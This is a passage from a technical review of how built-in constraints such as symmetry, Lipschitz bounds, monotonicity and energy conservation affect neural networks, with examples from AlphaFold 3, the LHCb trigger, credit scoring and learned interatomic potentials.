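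Combinations of symmetries may be harder to learn because the training data has to cover more transformations. A rotation in space has three degrees of freedom and a shift has three more, so the same number of random copies is spread over six dimensions. Small errors in each learned symmetry can also add up.

The researchers then tested the transformer on larger transformations than it had trained on.

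| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 units | 1.5 to 3 units |
| Scale | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The learned invariance largely carried over to the new ranges. Changes of scale hurt performance only slightly, while shifts hurt it the most. Shifts were also the most harmful on a separate task, predicting properties of molecules. DeepSets, a simpler architecture for sets of points, did little better than guessing on the larger shifts.

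Santos-Escriche and colleagues found patterns inside the transformer that help explain why it could extrapolate. After training with shifts, its attention concentrated on one landmark point of each object, and the next step appeared to subtract that point's position from the others, giving relative positions that do not change when the object moves. After training with rotations, the attention pattern barely changed when the object turned. This is possible because attention can depend on inner products between points, which rotation does not change.

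Transformers thus seem well suited to the symmetries that matter most in the physical sciences, which may be why augmentation has worked there. Santos-Escriche and colleagues conclude that augmentation does not replace built-in equivariance equally well for every symmetry. Their networks had only about 51,000 parameters, so larger models may learn the harder symmetries more easily.

### AlphaFold 3

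The best-known system to give up a built-in symmetry is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Rotating or shifting a protein changes its coordinates but not its shape. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, AlphaFold 2 accounted for this by producing the structure with a transformer equivariant to rotations and shifts. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, starts from random atomic positions and removes the noise step by step, using a network that is not equivariant. Instead, the system applies random rotations and shifts to the network's input, both in training and in use.

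The change was part of a broader redesign. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, AlphaFold 3 works directly on atomic coordinates and no longer uses reference frames specific to amino acids. This allows one system to handle proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules. Brehmer and colleagues write that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures. Santos-Escriche and colleagues attribute the wider move towards augmentation to simpler code and lower computing requirements at similar accuracy. AlphaFold 3's success shows that a system can do without built-in equivariance, but it doesn't show what equivariance would have added, because so much else changed between the two versions.

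AlphaFold 3's design permits a failure that an equivariant architecture would rule out. In training, the predicted structure is aligned with the true one before it is scored, so the loss does not penalise a wrong orientation. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* describes a function that exploits this by memorising one structure and returning it in the same orientation, however the noisy input is rotated. Its training loss would be close to zero, but it would fail to generate realistic structures. An equivariant network cannot represent this function, because its output has to rotate with its input. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not report observing this failure in AlphaFold 3.

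### What a learned symmetry does not guarantee

A symmetry built into the architecture holds for every input and every setting of the weights, apart from rounding errors. When a model has to learn the symmetry instead, we know it holds only as far as we have tested it. The usual test averages the error over random transformations, and that average can be very low even when the model fails badly at a few orientations.

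Averaging predictions over a finite group of transformations at test time can restore the guarantee of invariance. For quarter-turns, this requires four runs of the model per prediction. For rotations by any angle, averaging over a random sample reduces the inconsistency but does not remove it. Training could instead have used an exactly invariant architecture, though this would need more complicated code.

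In either case, the architecture guarantees that the model's outputs are consistent, but not that they are correct. If an invariant model misses a tumour in one orientation, it misses it in all four, so a second scan at another of those angles will not help it find the tumour.

Building in a symmetry that is false for some inputs makes certain errors unavoidable. Santos-Escriche and colleagues used eight block shapes from the game Tetris, two of which are mirror images of each other. A model with built-in invariance to reflections must give both the same answer, however much data it trains on. A model with this invariance that predicts whether a drug is toxic would have the same problem, because a molecule and its mirror image can have very different effects in the body. Its designers could still build in invariance to rotations and shifts, but not to reflections.

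## Monotonic networks and networks with bounded sensitivity

A built-in symmetry fixes how a model responds to particular transformations of its input, such as a quarter-turn. Designers can also limit how much the output changes for any given change in the input, or ensure that the output never decreases, or never increases, as a chosen input variable rises. Both restrictions hold for every input and every setting of the weights.

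### Bounding the sensitivity of each layer

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. For images, the usual distance is Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

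Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If one layer can triple a change and the next can double it, together they can make it at most six times as large. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. Ten layers with norm 2 therefore give a bound of 1,024, although the network's true constant may be far lower. If every layer's norm is at most 1, the network's constant is also at most 1.

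*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to impose this limit. A penalty in the training loss encourages the limit without enforcing it, so the norms end up only close to 1. The architecture can enforce the limit strictly by computing each weight matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives an admissible matrix, such as dividing a matrix by its spectral norm. The optimiser can also enforce it strictly by moving only between admissible matrices.

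Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as strong as those of convolutional networks.

### From a bound to a certificate

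A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose each score is L-Lipschitz and the top score leads by m. A change of size d in the input can lower the top score by at most Ld and raise any other score by at most Ld, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Ld. Therefore, no change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the answer. With m = 0.6 and L = 1, this certified distance is 0.3. If the vector of scores as a whole is L-Lipschitz, with its movement measured by Euclidean distance, the certified distance rises to m/(√2·L), or 0.42 in this example, because the top score and another score cannot both move by the full Ld.

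Computing this certificate takes one run of the model. For an ordinary ReLU network, deciding exactly whether any change of a given size can alter the answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

A large lead does not guarantee robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 erased it. A Lipschitz network had a certificate covering every change up to about 0.24.

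The certificate also fails if the software underestimates L. One popular method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues cite a study of a published certifier that had such flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, but the researchers found alterations within that distance that changed the network's answer.

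### Norms in the complexity term

The same norms appear in a generalisation bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, derived by bounding the Rademacher complexity. For any margin γ above zero, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most the share of training examples on which the correct class leads by γ or less, plus a complexity term. Leaving out logarithms and a small term for the probability of failure, the complexity term is proportional to

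B · R / (γ√n).

Here B is the typical size of an input and n is the number of examples. R is the product of the layers' spectral norms, multiplied by a correction for how the weights are spread within each layer. The width of the network enters only through a logarithm.

The bound has to compare R with the margin, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes both R and every lead ten times as large without changing any answer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the margin without this correction would be invalid. For the same reason, shrinking the norms helps only if training can still find a function with large leads.

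Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on the image network AlexNet, using true and random labels. The product of the norms closely tracked the generalisation gap, and the corrected margins were smaller for random labels. The measure can distinguish true labels from random ones, but Nagarajan and Kolter found that bounds of this kind, among others, grew as they added data.

A network with a limited L can still memorise its training data. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) reports Lipschitz networks that fit random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly. But the limit does restrict the margins. Suppose a single score is positive for one class and negative for the other, with L = 1. If two images with different labels lie 0.1 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.1, so a network that fits both labels must give at least one image a score within 0.05 of zero.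 For that image, the bound guarantees the label only against changes smaller than 0.05.

### Building in a direction

A function is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with all others fixed, never lowers the output. (A function that never rises is also monotonic, and flipping the input's sign turns one case into the other.) Nolte and colleagues obtain this property from bounded sensitivity. They start with a network g whose partial derivatives all lie between −L and L. They then add L times each input in the set S of inputs that must have a non-negative effect:

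f(x) = g(x) + L · Σ xᵢ, summed over all i in S.

For an input in S, the derivative is

∂f/∂xᵢ = ∂g/∂xᵢ + L,

which lies between 0 and 2L. Inputs outside S keep slopes between −L and L, so their effect can go either way.

For the coma scale, the input could be 15 minus the score, so that higher means worse. With L = 1, misleading records might give g a slope of −0.8 over some range, but f would still rise by 0.2 per point. Training can push the slope of g no lower than −1, which would make f flat.

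The construction needs a separate limit on each partial derivative. Nolte and colleagues get this by measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs. A Euclidean limit would restrict the derivatives jointly. With two inputs in S and L = 1, the slopes of g could not both reach −1 at the same point, so f could never be flat in both inputs at once. If the two slopes were equal, they could go no lower than −0.71.

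### The objection that such networks are too weak

Limiting the norms of a network's layers can rule out more functions than intended. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) showed that ReLU networks whose layers have norms of at most 1 cannot represent the absolute value |x|, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1.

A natural attempt to represent |x| uses a first layer that turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) and a last layer that multiplies both numbers by 1/√2 and adds them. Each layer has norm 1, but ReLU replaces the negative number in the pair with zero, so the output is |x|/2, which has half the required slope.

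Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of numbers. For example, GroupSort turns the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). If the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, the output is exactly |x|. GroupSort only reorders the numbers, so it keeps all their values. They proved that GroupSort networks with suitable weight limits can approximate any Lipschitz function. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks in which layers add their output to their input. According to Brau and colleagues, such proofs cover only functions with a single output, and the case of several class scores remains open.

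Monotonic networks had a similar problem. An older design makes every weight non-negative. With ReLU, it can represent only convex functions, whose slopes never decrease, so it cannot represent a risk that rises steeply and then levels off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network can represent the missing functions if it alternates between activations that flatten out on the left and activations that flatten out on the right.

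Small networks of this type can also do well in practice. On a set of loan records, a network by Nolte and colleagues reached 65.28% accuracy with 69 parameters, while an earlier monotonic method reached 65.2% with 8,502. Both methods were monotonic, so the comparison does not measure how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

These results largely answer the objection about what the architectures can represent. They do not show that the right function has a small Lipschitz constant, or that training will find a good approximation to it.

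### Certified accuracy on images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover at least a given distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results so far for Lipschitz networks.

| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
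| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

These distances are very short. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image, moves each value by about 0.65 of one of its 256 possible levels. Even so, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 11 to 12 points below ordinary accuracy at that distance, and 37 to 42 points below at three times the distance. Some images without a certificate may also be stable, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under changes of that size.

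Training a network to certify larger distances also lowers its ordinary accuracy. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a distance of 1. It reached 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% for an earlier network, but its ordinary accuracy was 41.0% instead of 57.0%. Networks without a Lipschitz limit have far higher ordinary accuracy than either figure.

Larger models may narrow the gap. The ImageNet models have about two billion parameters, and certified accuracy was still rising as Hu and colleagues widened their networks. More data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

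### Selecting collisions at CERN

The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses both restrictions to decide which particle collisions to keep. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) explain in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* that the experiment's software has to reduce about 4 terabytes of data per second to 10 gigabytes per second, and that the collisions it discards cannot be recovered.

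One task is to find particles containing a beauty quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. Physicists also hope to catch unknown particles that travel further, but they cannot include examples of them in the training data. The simulated data do contain extreme cases caused by detector faults, which are labelled as background. In a simplified version of the task with two inputs, an ordinary network learned to reject decays far from the collision point, which might include the most interesting ones. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) presents an architecture developed to prevent this.

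The version for pairs of particle tracks has nine inputs. Four of them, including measures of the tracks' momentum and of how far they pass from the collision point, can never lower the score by rising. Delaney and colleagues chose the Lipschitz limit so that errors within the detector's normal resolution could not change the score much. In simulations of a decay absent from the training data, the network kept more of the particles that travelled furthest than an unrestricted network of the same size, and did about as well on the rest. The simplified version had made a similar improvement but lost a few percent of all the decays.

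According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the new network also outperforms LHCb's previous decision trees. LHCb has since adopted small Lipschitz networks to recognise electrons and muons. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set L to the smallest value that did not reduce accuracy. In simulations, these networks generally beat the simple thresholds they replaced.

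The guarantee did not ensure that the chance of keeping a long-lived particle was independent of its lifetime, which many of the physicists' measurements require. Lifetime is not an input to the network, and as it increases, several inputs change together, including some whose effect on the output has no fixed direction. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this became a problem when the average number of visible collisions per beam crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. The software sometimes combined tracks from different collisions, which looked like a particle with a very long lifetime. Training on such cases made the networks more likely to reject particles with long lifetimes.

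For one simulated decay, the share of particles that the two-track network kept fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each picosecond of lifetime beyond four. Albrecht and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for undesirable dependence on lifetime, which reduced the drop to 1.1 points. For the three-track network, the penalty reduced the drop from 2.2 points to 0.7, with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The physicists needed this soft preference because the hard restriction applied only to the network's inputs, which did not include lifetime.

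### Credit scoring

Lenders also use monotonic models. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes boosted decision trees with monotonic constraints as the de facto standard in credit modelling. Such a model adds up many small trees, and the software keeps each tree monotonic in the constrained inputs. Without the constraint, a customer could get a better score for having debts longer overdue. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) notes that this would be unfair and could give customers a reason to delay payment.

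Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much these constraints reduce AUC on five public datasets. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Koklev also reversed the direction of every constraint to see how much harm a wrong assumption would do. The table gives the relative loss of AUC for XGBoost, the library used for both tests.

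| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | Loss, intended directions | Loss, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

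The intended constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The German test set was too small to show a clear effect in either direction. For the Polish companies, Koklev suggests that constraining so many inputs left the model with too little flexibility for the amount of data. But a correct constraint should help most when data is scarce. Another possible explanation is that some of the 41 directions are wrong for these companies, which would also explain why reversing them did so little further damage.

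Koklev recommends leaving an input such as age unconstrained, because its relation to default is often U-shaped. In the construction of Nolte and colleagues, g can cancel the added slope but cannot reverse it. If predicted risk is constrained not to fall with age, it can at best stay flat where the true risk falls, and more data would not help, as in the temperature example.

### Changes that should alter the answer

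Sometimes a small change in the input should change the answer. Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as healthy, with the top score 0.6 above the next, and each score has L = 1. The certificate then guarantees the same classification after any change smaller than 0.3. Adding a faint spot of eight pixels, each brighter by a tenth of the full range, changes the image by only 0.28, so the model would still classify the X-ray as healthy even if the spot were an early tumour.

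A model under the Lipschitz limit could avoid this error by giving a narrower lead to a healthy image that closely resembles a diseased one, but training for long certificates rewards wide leads. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same effect even in models trained to resist only very small changes.

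### Harms without a small change

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a model confidently misses a large tumour, the certificate means only that it will also miss the tumour in similar images. Neither restriction would have protected the patients of the hypothetical cancer centre, where the predictions were accurate.

Many of the models that Pias and colleagues tested reacted too little to dangerous vital signs, and neither restriction prevents this. A Lipschitz limit only caps how strongly a model can react. Monotonicity rules out a reaction in the wrong direction but does not require the model to react.

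Designers can require the output to respond to an input by adding (L + c) times that input instead of L times, which makes the output's slope with respect to that input at least c. But they would then need to know how much each input matters, as well as the direction of its effect.

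## Conservation laws in learned simulations of atoms

Physicists who simulate atoms know that the total energy of an isolated group of atoms stays constant, whereas lenders and doctors can rarely be certain that a restriction is true. Physicists can build this law into a learned model or leave it out, then run both versions and compare the results. Failures in this field are wrong scientific results rather than injuries, but researchers can measure them precisely.

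### Learned interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential is a function V that gives the potential energy of a group of atoms from their positions and chemical elements. The force on each atom is the downhill slope of V,

F = −∂V/∂r,

where r is the atom's position. A molecular dynamics program computes these forces, moves every atom for about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) and repeats. A million such steps cover one nanosecond.

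Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies and forces but are too slow for long simulations, so researchers train neural networks on a limited number of them. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes how these networks have developed from tools for a single substance into general-purpose models that cover many kinds of chemistry.

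A conservative model learns the potential energy V and differentiates it to get the forces. A direct-force model predicts the forces as a separate output. Skipping the differentiation makes the direct-force model two to three times faster in use, which matters because the simulation needs new forces at every step.

A conservative model computes the forces on atoms as the negative gradient of an energy, so it cannot represent most ways of assigning forces to them. Whatever its weights, its forces do no net work when the atoms move along a path that returns them to where they started. If a model predicts forces directly, those forces may do net work each time around the path, which creates or destroys energy.

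### Heating in simulated water

In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) trained a conservative and a direct-force version of the PET network on the same quantum calculations for liquid water. They then simulated an isolated body of water, whose temperature should fluctuate around its starting value.

| | Conservative | Direct-force |
|---|---|---|
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 19.4 | 24.8 |
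| Computing time per atom (milliseconds) | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Violation of energy conservation, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Temperature of isolated water | Steady | Rises about 7 degrees per picosecond |

Both force errors are small compared with the forces within a water molecule, which are typically around 4,000 meV/Å. But at 7 degrees per picosecond, water at room temperature would reach its normal boiling point in about ten picoseconds, or 10,000 one-femtosecond steps. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model that had not been trained on this water dataset, heated the water ten times as fast.

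The measure of violation uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how each component of force changes when each coordinate changes. If the forces come from an energy, J is symmetric: moving atom A slightly changes the force on atom B exactly as much as the same movement of B changes the force on A. The violation λ compares the size of the antisymmetric part with the size of the whole matrix:

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖.

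The conservation law accounts for only part of the difference in force error. Differentiating an energy also lets the force on an atom depend on atoms about twice as far away. In versions trained only on forces, adding a layer to extend the network's range cut the error from 32.8 to 24.3 for direct forces and from 20.8 to 18.6 for conservative forces.

### How small errors accumulate

An invented example shows how a violation of 0.004 can matter. Suppose a spring of stiffness k pulls a particle towards a point, and a model adds a sideways force 0.004 times as strong as the pull. If the particle moves in a circle of radius r in the direction of the sideways force, that force does work of 2πr × 0.004kr, or about 0.025kr², per circuit. The particle's total energy is kr², so it grows by 2.5% per circuit and doubles in about 28 circuits. A particle circling the other way loses energy, but any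 other motion is a mixture of these two circular motions, and the growing one eventually dominates.

A conservative model's errors are errors in the potential energy V, so the simulation conserves a slightly wrong energy and the errors cannot keep adding heat. Moving the atoms in finite steps also introduces errors. With conservative forces and a suitable stepping method, these cause only small fluctuations in energy, because the method very nearly conserves a slightly altered energy. A direct-force model has no such energy for the method to conserve.

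A conservative model can be less accurate than a direct-force model but more stable. Bigi and colleagues also tested an older conservative architecture. Its average force error was 41.4 meV/Å, two-thirds higher than the direct-force PET model's, but the temperature in its simulation stayed steady.

The overall value of λ also obscures the violation between distant atoms, because nearby atoms interact most strongly and dominate the Jacobian. For distant pairs, the antisymmetric part was about as large as the interaction itself, so the violation may distort collective motions of many molecules the most. λ does not reliably predict heating either. Equiformer, another general-purpose direct-force model, had a slightly higher λ than ORB (0.017 versus 0.015) but heated the water far more slowly, at about the same rate as the direct-force PET model.

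Researchers also use potentials to find stable structures by letting atoms follow the forces until the forces fall to zero. Direct forces can drive the atoms round a loop indefinitely. Under strict success criteria, ORB, a direct-force model, completed 9% of these searches for liquid water and 1% for a set of distorted small molecules. Two conservative general-purpose models completed between 83% and 94%. But the direct-force PET model completed 52% for liquid water, close to the 58% its conservative counterpart completed, so a more accurate direct-force model can reduce this problem.

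### Why thermostats only partly help

Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to keep the temperature near a target. The thermostat can remove the excess heat, but the direct-force model keeps adding more.

A local thermostat applies friction and random kicks to each atom separately. A weak one left the direct-force PET model 12.8 degrees too hot. A strong one brought the average temperature to within 0.1 degrees of the target, but slowed the diffusion of molecules about fivefold. The simulation then has to run about five times as long to sample the same range of arrangements, which more than cancels the speed gained from predicting forces directly.

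A global thermostat avoids most of this disruption by rescaling all velocities together. The table gives the temperatures with such a thermostat set to 300 kelvin.

| Model | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative PET | 300.1 | 299.6 | 301.0 |
| Direct-force PET | 300.3 | 295.6 | 309.9 |
| ORB | 301.0 | 336.2 | 229.5 |
| Hybrid | 300.0 | 299.9 | 300.1 |

In equilibrium, hydrogen and oxygen atoms must have the same temperature. In ORB's simulation of water, their temperatures differed by more than 100 degrees, although the average was almost right. Rescaling the velocities at every step to keep the total energy constant had a similar result with another direct-force model, because correcting the total does not correct how the energy is distributed among the atoms.

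The hybrid in the last row is a single network that can compute both kinds of force. The program uses direct forces for most steps, and at every eighth step it also computes the conservative forces and corrects the motion. The two kinds of force nearly agree, so the discrepancy over eight steps is small, and the correction removes it before it builds up. If conservative forces take 2.7 times as long to compute as direct ones, computing them at every eighth step adds 1.7/8, or 21%, to the running time of a direct-force simulation. Bigi and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 20%, with results almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. That accuracy was observed in tests but is not guaranteed, because most steps still use direct forces.

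### Why rotational symmetry is easier to learn

Both versions of PET learn rotational symmetry from randomly rotated training examples instead of having it built in, and the conservative version still gives stable simulations. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) explains why some physical laws are easier to learn than others by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure would be needed to cover each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 ångström.

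| Property | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | About 3 × 10^32 |
| Energy conservation | No simple method known |

Models can learn rotational symmetry from data because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Almost all current models have symmetry under shifts and reordering of atoms built in. Transformed copies of a single example cannot teach energy conservation, because it constrains how the forces at neighbouring arrangements of atoms relate to each other. Training could in principle penalise λ, but computing the full Jacobian takes about three extra evaluations per atom.

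Errors in rotational symmetry are also easy to detect and correct. A researcher can rotate the input and check whether the forces rotate with it. During a simulation, turning the atoms to a new random orientation before each evaluation adds almost no computation and keeps the errors from building up in one direction.

Small errors in learned rotational symmetry can still change the result of a simulation. One crystal form of titanium is unstable at low temperature, but perfect symmetry makes the force on every atom zero, so an exactly symmetric model leaves the crystal unchanged. PET is only approximately symmetric, and its small errors pushed the crystal into a different, more stable structure. That may be useful for finding stable materials, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to study the original crystal.

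### Testing 64 models without reference data

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tests 64 published models against physical laws that hold for every material, so it needs no quantum calculations for comparison. Each of the 14 tests gives a score from 0 to 1. One test moves an atom along a bond and checks whether the force matches the slope of the energy.

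ORB-v3, a successor to the ORB model, comes in versions that share a main network but compute forces differently. Deriving the forces from the energy raised the score on the bond test from 0.21 to 0.82, and the score on a test of whether pairs of coordinates affect each other equally from 0.13 to 0.42. Neither score reached 1, even though the forces came from an energy. These tests use finite movements, so rounding errors and a rough energy surface also lower the scores.

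Another test compares the Jacobian's effect along random pairs of directions, which requires an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of atoms. Monitoring energy conservation this way is therefore faster than calculating the whole Jacobian, although it is less direct than rotating an input.

The overall scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.01 among models with broadly similar reported accuracy. Each overall score is a geometric mean, so one component score near zero pulls it down. PET-OAM-XL, a large conservative member of the PET family, scored 0.997 on the bond test but 0.11 overall, mainly because it scored 0.000 for rotational symmetry. With a tolerance of 0.001, a symmetry error of 0.01 scores e^−10, or about 0.00005. A zero may therefore reflect an error that is harmless in practice or easy to correct.

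A model can also score high and still be inaccurate. A simple textbook formula for the force between two atoms scored 0.99, although it describes most real materials badly.

### The case for unconstrained models

Many researchers expect large models to learn physical laws by themselves, given enough data. Results for PET give this view some support. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues tested a PET model with 730 million parameters on a benchmark for discovering stable materials. They report an F1 score of 0.924, a measure that combines missed discoveries and false alarms. The best competing open model scored 0.925. On a set of molecular benchmarks, a smaller PET model had the lowest energy error in all seven categories and the lowest force error in five.

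These models do not enforce rotational symmetry, but their main results use conservative forces. For the materials benchmark, the researchers first trained the network to predict forces directly, which is faster, and then fine-tuned it to derive forces from the energy. They found that direct-force models often did worse in applications than conservative ones, even when their test accuracy was equal or better. They recommend using direct forces early in training or alongside conservative forces. The evidence for dropping rotational symmetry therefore does not extend to dropping energy conservation.

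Direct-force models sometimes report lower errors on benchmarks. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, suggest that this is because the models can fit energies and forces separately, without making them consistent. Whether the extra speed is worth the inconsistency depends on the use, and direct forces may be adequate for some searches for stable structures. Larger datasets should also reduce the violations, since the forces in the data are conservative. Creed and colleagues consider it an open question whether built-in physics will keep its advantage at very large scale.

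### Accurate predictions and wrong sampling

Energy conservation prevents the kind of runaway heating seen in the water simulations, but a conservative model can still give almost entirely wrong results. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove this for simulations at a fixed temperature. Such a simulation should visit each arrangement x with probability proportional to e^(−V(x)/kT), where kT is the thermal energy. They measure the sampling error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 1 means that the distributions do not overlap.

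They prove that, for large systems, a smooth conservative model can have average energy and force errors that shrink exponentially with the number of atoms while its sampling error approaches 1. They construct such a model by adding a deep well to the energy in a region that the true system almost never visits.

Suppose a system of 100 atoms visits some region of configurations with probability e^−200, so no dataset would include it. If the model underestimates the energy there by 3 kT per atom, or 300 kT in total, it multiplies the region's weight by e^300, making the region about e^100 times as probable as everything else combined. But this mistake contributes only about 10^−41 kT to the root-mean-square energy error, because the true system almost never visits the region.

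A second construction matches the energy and forces exactly at every training example but surrounds each one with a steep basin. A simulation that starts from a training example stays trapped in its basin for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. The model's long-run distribution is accurate, but no practical simulation reaches it.

A learned model with locality and symmetry built in can still produce the wrong long-run distribution. Locality means that each atom's energy depends only on its surroundings. Ananth and Yue show, under explicit assumptions, that a local and fully symmetric model can still slightly favour a wrong structure, such as a distorted crystal. Locality may make the error easier to detect, because the same error recurs at every atom. But these errors add up, so as the system grows, the sampling becomes almost completely wrong even though the error per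 atom stays small.

### A limit on the energy everywhere

A restriction on the energy itself does rule out a wrong long-run distribution. The learned energy V̂ must never fall more than δ below the true energy, even at arrangements that the system almost never visits:

V̂(x) ≥ V(x) − δ for every x.

It must also be at most δ′ too high on a set of arrangements with total probability of at least 1 − η. The sampling error is then at most

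1 − e^(−(δ + δ′)/kT) + η.

If δ and δ′ are both 0.05kT and η is 0.01, this is about 0.105. The condition is hard to meet because it limits the error in the total energy. For 100 atoms at room temperature, 0.05kT is about 0.013 meV per atom. The conservative PET model's average energy error on water was 0.55 meV per atom.

The lower limit prevents deep false wells but not high false barriers, so a simulation could still get trapped. Limiting the error in both directions everywhere prevents both problems, provided the true system settles quickly and the learned energy surface has limited curvature.

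Designers usually don't know the true energy everywhere, so they cannot impose the lower limit exactly. They can approximate it by adding a fixed energy that rises steeply outside the region covered by the data. Ananth and Yue tried this on a simplified argon crystal, using networks without built-in symmetry or locality. Without the added energy, the force error on held-out data for 128 atoms was about 0.001, but simulations from all four trained networks left the crystal. The atoms' mean-square displacement averaged 641 times the correct value. Increasing the training set from 80,000 to 500,000 examples did not fix this. Adding the fixed energy brought the displacement to within 2% of the correct value.

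That energy is a structural prior meant to rule out the failure itself. The experiment does not show how often the problem arises in practical models, which usually have more structure, and the theorems show only that such failures are possible.

### Test error as evidence of reliability

Hänseroth and Dreßler describe a failure in a more realistic model. They fine-tuned a conservative general-purpose model in three ways on 572 quantum calculations for molybdenum disulfide (a layered material) with some sulfur atoms missing. They then simulated a related crystal made of rings of sulfur atoms.

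| Fine-tuning method | Force error (eV/Å) | Overall certification score | Simulation of the sulfur crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust all weights | 0.055 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| Add a small set of new weights | 0.060 | 0.88 | Completed 10,000 steps |
| Also train on some of the original data | 0.151 | 0.99 | Completed 10,000 steps |

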